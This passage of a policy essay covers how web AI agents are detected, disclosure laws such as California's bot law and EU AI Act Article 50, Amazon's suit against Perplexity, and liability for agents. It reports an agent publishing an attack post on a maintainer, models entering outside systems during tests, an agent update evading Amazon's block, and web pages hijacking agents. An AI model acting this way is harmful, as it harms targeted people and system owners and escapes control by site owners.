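Signed requests don't give people the same benefit, because a detector still has to judge everyone who doesn't sign. For example, a site might get a million visits, 10,000 of them by agents, and use a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other visitors. The detector flags 9,000 agents and 9,900 others, so its precision is about 48%. If half of the agents sign and skip the detector, it flags 4,500 agents and the same 9,900 others. Its precision falls to about 31%, and as many people as before have to prove that they are not machines.

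The agents that remain unsigned may also be harder to detect than average, since they include those trying to hide. Others may run on the user's own computer and share its browser. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe visits shared by a person and an agent. A cooperative agent could mark exactly which part of such a visit it carried out, because agents sign individual requests and not whole visits. Without its signature, the shop has to guess which requests came from the agent.

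The most familiar problem is still that a blocked agent can switch to a new address, much as Twitter's spammers replaced suspended accounts with new ones. A site can respond by limiting what new addresses may do until they have a good record, for example by letting them read pages but not place orders. This makes a new address less useful to a scraper, but the same limits apply to honest newcomers.

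## 2018–2026: laws on disclosure and responsibility for automated actors

An operator has little reason to identify its agent if websites will then block it. A legislature can change this by requiring disclosure, as California tried to do for social bots before web agents existed. California was the first US state to require some bots to disclose that they were bots, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*. The 2018 law, SB 1001, took effect on 1 July 2019.

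### California's test of intent

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* restricts the use of bots to communicate or interact online with people in California. It applies only when the person using the bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and wants to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable.

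These conditions allow a good deal of pretence. Suppose a shoe company runs a bot called Emma, which poses as a customer. If Emma truthfully writes only that a pair of boots is waterproof, the company has misled readers about who is writing but perhaps not about the content. If Emma claims to have worn the boots for two winters, the content is false too.

California's bot law covers automated accounts for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person, as Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) explains. A cyborg, an account run partly by a person and partly by software, can therefore fall outside it. The law would probably not have applied to the researchers behind the undisclosed Reddit experiment, even if all their readers had been in California, because they reviewed the comments before posting them and wanted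 to change opinions rather than sell anything.

The statute fits a shopping agent even less well. It counts companies as persons, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 bill analysis, *AB 410 (Wilson)*, so a shop could in principle be misled. But the agent usually works in its user's own account, which the user also operates by hand, and it buys things instead of encouraging others to buy. An agent that haggles with a seller and invents a rival offer would come closer to what the statute covers.

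People deceived by a bot can't sue under the law itself. Mondaq expected regulators and plaintiffs to try using California's unfair competition law instead. The legislature also exempted the service providers of online platforms, so the law didn't require Twitter to look for undeclared bots.

If a bot doesn't disclose that it is automated, someone has to suspect it, then find out who uses it and prove what that person intended. A detector can help only with the first step. The best evidence of intent would probably be correspondence, such as a candidate's instructions to a marketing firm. A regulator may be able to demand this correspondence, but a voter who has argued with a suspicious account cannot.

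The intent requirement protects people from false accusations in court, because a high bot score doesn't show what a person intended. It doesn't apply to accusations made elsewhere, such as those made by Twitter users on the basis of Botometer scores.

### The attempt to remove the intent requirement

In 2025, California Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill to extend the duty to all bots, whatever their purpose. The March version would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when someone asked, and avoid misleading anyone about its identity. The committee sensibly proposed adding a way to enforce these duties and placing them on the person who uses the bot, who, unlike the bot, can be fined.

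The March version also widened the definition of a bot to include accounts whose posts were substantially all "the result of generative artificial intelligence". Someone who had a chatbot write all her posts but published them by hand might have had to call her account a bot. The committee proposed refining this definition. Its analysis also describes the existing law as covering accounts designed to "mimic or behave like the account of a person", which differs from the definition that Akin Gump quotes. Researchers had also long disagreed over whether a bot has to imitate a person or only be automated.

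Supporters of the bill included a state psychiatrists' association, while the campaign group Oakland Privacy opposed it. The committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't comply, but thought that disclosure by everyone else would show people how common bots are and make them more watchful. If most bots carry a label, however, readers may instead assume that an account without one belongs to a person, which would help the bots that break the law.

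The evidence on the number of bots was poor. The committee cited estimates that between 25% and 68% of Twitter accounts were bots in 2022, and the upper figure was about twice what even Musk's team had claimed. It also said that Meta had acted against 1.4 billion bots, but the Meta page it cited was about fake accounts, which people can run by hand. Totals like these couldn't have supported a penalty, which would have required proof about an individual account.

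A later version of California's AB 410 made violators liable for a civil penalty. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned that this could lead to more numerous and complicated cases, at a potentially significant cost to the courts. The Assembly had passed the bill by early June, but the Senate committee held it on 29 August 2025, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

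### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires disclosure regardless of intent. Under Article 50, the *provider* of an AI system, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must design it so that people who interact with it directly are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that it is an AI. The provider is exempt if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty applies from 2 August 2026.

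The article also requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public about matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The duty to inform in Article 50 protects people, so it probably does not require a web agent to identify itself to a website. An agent that loads a product page and pays may deal only with the shop's server, and its user already knows it is an AI. If the agent then writes to the shop's customer service and an employee answers, the employee has a much stronger claim to be told that it is an AI. The provider could still argue that it intended the agent to interact only with its user. How far Article 50 covers a general-purpose agent may therefore depend on what its provider could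 expect it to do.

Article 50 has one practical advantage over the California law. Its duty applies to how a product is designed, so a regulator can test the product directly instead of looking for undisclosed agents among millions of visitors. The regulator can ask it to write to a stranger and check whether the stranger learns that it is an AI. But this test would miss users who tell the agent to hide what it is, or who remove the notice from an open-source program.

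A provider loses time and money if such a test is wrong, but can show how its product works. A person whom a reader mistakes for an AI is worse off, because she has no system to submit for testing.

### Amazon and the agent that did not give its name

Neither law clearly obliges a shopping agent to identify itself to a shop. Amazon tried to get a similar result from the courts by suing the start-up Perplexity under laws against hacking. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. A customer who has signed in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find or buy a product.

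Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. According to Amazon's account, reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that, after the block, it knowingly changed the name its agent presented.

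In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification and so hindering Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon also complained that Perplexity's Comet browser made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add products to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued in November, and in its complaint called Comet's visits a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and called the demand a threat to user choice.

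Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet browser to indicate in its User-Agent header when a customer had switched on the Assistant. This would have let Amazon recognise the agent and block it.

### The first ruling

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and on its Californian counterpart. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

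On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued, although she had earlier indicated the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. To reach the $5,000, she counted the many hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to block Comet and detect it in future. In her view, the cost of detecting an agent that doesn't identify itself could therefore count as damage done by its operator.

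The appeals court paused the order about a week after it was issued, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and later extended the pause until it had decided the appeal.

### Does an agent have its user's rights?

Perplexity argued that its customers, not the company itself, accessed Amazon. In a filing quoted in PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, it wrote that Apple is not visiting Amazon when a person goes there using Safari, and that the same should hold for Comet. Safari can even fill in an address and card number at checkout. Perplexity also argued that any intention behind the Assistant's actions belonged to the user, since the software had none of its own.

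Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant decides where to click. Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper, and the Assistant followed directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon therefore wanted the court to attribute the Assistant's actions to Perplexity.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with Perplexity in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* on 4 August 2026. Smith (2026), writing for a panel of three judges, explained that Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool.

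The court found no earlier case that matched. It had once held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told the company to stop, but it had assumed access without discussing it. A lower court had found no unlawful access by a BrandTotal browser extension that recorded data Facebook sent to users anyway. The Assistant seemed to do more than that extension, because it navigates the site.

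The panel also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's reading, its customers could have become accomplices to a federal crime by asking an agent to shop, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted this.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges thought customers who chose to use an agent might not blame Amazon for the agent's choices. Amazon's security expert had described only one risk that involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said Amazon had shown no lost sales, no fall in traffic and no dissatisfied customer in eight months.

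The ruling doesn't give an agent every right its user has. The judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A customer who has agreed not to use an agent can't pass on a permission she doesn't have. Perplexity won on the question of who accessed the computer, but whether that person was allowed to use an agent remains unresolved.

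### Reactions to the ruling

The digital rights group EFF, which had supported Perplexity in court, thought the decision was legally and technically right because users operate the tool. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and had lost the power to set terms for them, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

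A software industry association backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the decision "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

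The association's concern about uncertainty had some basis, because the judges left open whether a company that exercised more control over its agent might itself count as accessing the site. The law firm Cooley advised developers in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that agents which do not use the customer's computer as a relay, such as cloud agents, carry more legal risk.

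This gives operators a reason to run agents on their users' computers, where the agents face the least legal risk under the CFAA but are also the hardest for websites to detect.

### From hacking law to contract

Amazon changed its approach in September and began relying on contract law, according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who had sent Muse to shop saw a message that continued access by an unauthorised agent would violate conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

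Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta said at launch that Muse has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses them from secure storage. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should act openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

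Breaches of these conditions are easier to notice than breaches of the California law. When an agent signs in to a customer's account, Amazon can see which customer it works for and only has to establish that software is using the account. Amazon evidently did this with both Comet and Muse, at least for a time.

Errors mainly harm the customer. Someone who fills in forms automatically, or who relies on software to click for her because of a disability, might see the same warning without having used an agent. If Amazon closed her account, she could lose her order history, her saved addresses and the ability to return a purchase. Amazon could reduce the harm by asking her to confirm the order herself, which would take almost no effort for her or for someone who had used an agent.

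Operators also risk being falsely accused, because an impostor can use their agent's name. An operator can defend itself by pointing to the missing signature, but only if it signs all its requests instead of hiding its agent among ordinary browsers.

### Two incidents in which disclosure was not enough

A disclosure law would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post. He already knew that the writer was an AI agent, but he didn't know the name of the person behind it.

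The AI agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, which anyone can download, so knowing the software did not reveal who owned the agent. The best leads would have been records held by companies, such as the sign-up details for the account that submitted the code, the login history of the blog, and the payments for the language model. Shambaugh had no power to demand any of these. An owner who ran a free model at home and paid for no other services would have left even fewer traces.

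An investigator who had the owner's name would still have needed to know who decided to publish the post. The owner might have asked for it, given the agent a combative personality, or known nothing about the post until Shambaugh complained. The owner would deserve a different degree of blame in each case. A person could also write such a post and attribute it to an agent, much as people posed as agents on Moltbook. An investigator could distinguish these cases only with a record of the owner's instructions and the model's output, which the owner would probably hold.

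If readers had guessed at the owner and named the wrong programmer, she could have faced public anger over a post she had never seen, with no simple way to prove that the agent wasn't hers.

Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real outside systems during tests. When an agent enters a system, the owner may see only a network address and a list of actions, with nothing to connect them to a particular model. The developer can make that connection if it has kept a record of what its model did and when. But it has to look for the intrusion and be willing to report it, and a less scrupulous developer could stay silent.

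### Who should answer for an agent?

Four parties might be responsible when an agent causes harm, and a claim against each requires different evidence.

| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | Evidence needed | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent its task | What the user asked for and allowed | The original instruction and a signed delegation |
| Operator | Runs the software and can stop it | That its software acted, and how far it controlled the steps | Signed requests and logs of instructions sent to the agent |
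| Model developer | Trained the model that chose the action | That the model was at fault, and not the instruction or a hostile web page | The model's version, and its input and output at each step |
| Platform | Gave the agent an account or let it continue | What the platform knew, and when | Complaints, sign-up details and a history of its decisions |

One company or person can fill several of these roles. Google supplies both the model and the browser agent in Chrome, and a person who runs OpenClaw at home is both user and operator.

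Responsibility traditionally falls on the user. California's law binds the person who uses a bot, Google tells its customers that they are responsible for its agent's mistakes, and the Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who enters Amazon's computers. This is fair when the user asked for the harmful act, but much less fair when the user asked the agent for a pair of shoes and a web page hijacked it, because the user could not foresee or stop the attack.

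*The operator* can correct a fault for all its users at once and is usually easier to find than any of them, but it is hard to decide how much the operator controlled. In Perplexity's case, the screenshots and instructions passed through the company's servers, so the company could have recorded them. A court that made liability depend on control would need such records, but that rule would also give operators a reason not to keep them. A legal duty to keep the records for a fixed period would remove that incentive.

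*The model developer* is often further from the event. A bad action may also come from the software around the model, which shaped agents' behaviour in the study by Kang and colleagues. To test whether the model was responsible, an investigator could replay the recorded input and see whether the model made the same choice. This works only with the exact model version and the full input, including whatever the web page contained that day. Article 50 avoids the problem because it requires the provider to build the notice into the system, and checking this doesn't involve explaining a particular action.

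Platforms can act fastest because they can remove a post or suspend an account without knowing who owns it. California exempted them from its 2018 bot disclosure law. AB 410 would have deleted that exemption. The committee explained that platforms would then have to disclose the bots they used themselves, but it did not propose that they search for other people's. A platform that could be fined for missing a bot, but not for banning a person, would have a reason to flag too many accounts, so any duty to find bots would need to come with a right of appeal.

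Of these, the operator seems the best party to contact first with a complaint about a commercial agent, because it can stop the agent at once and probably knows which user gave the task. It could pass responsibility on to that user by producing the user's instruction. If it couldn't, it would bear the loss, which would encourage it to keep good records. This arrangement fails for agents like MJ Rathbun, whose operator is a private person nobody can find.

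### Records that both sides can check

The US government's work on agent identity deals mostly with evidence that a person authorised an agent's actions. A concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology outlines a project to demonstrate how existing standards could link an agent's actions to that authorisation. Because the paper only proposes a demonstration, it doesn't require anyone to identify an agent. The project starts with agents inside companies, where one employer can decide what every agent must log. Amazon can't set such rules for Perplexity's agents or for an agent running on a stranger's laptop.

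A log kept by one party also has limited value in a dispute. Suppose a customer says she asked for one phone and the operator says she asked for three. If only the operator holds the log, the operator could have changed the number, and the customer could claim that it did. If her device signed the instruction before the agent started, neither of them can alter it unnoticed. Comparing the signed instruction with the shop's own record of the order would show whether the extra phones came from her instruction or from something that happened afterwards.

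Records of the instructions users give their agents protect the accused as much as the accuser. If a shop suspected a customer of testing stolen cards, she could use the records to show that she had asked only for a price comparison. But they might also reveal her health, debts or plans to change jobs. The parties could limit this by storing a hash of the instruction with the order and leaving the text on her device. In a dispute, she could release the text for anyone to check against the hash. If she refused, a court would have to decide whether to hold that against her.
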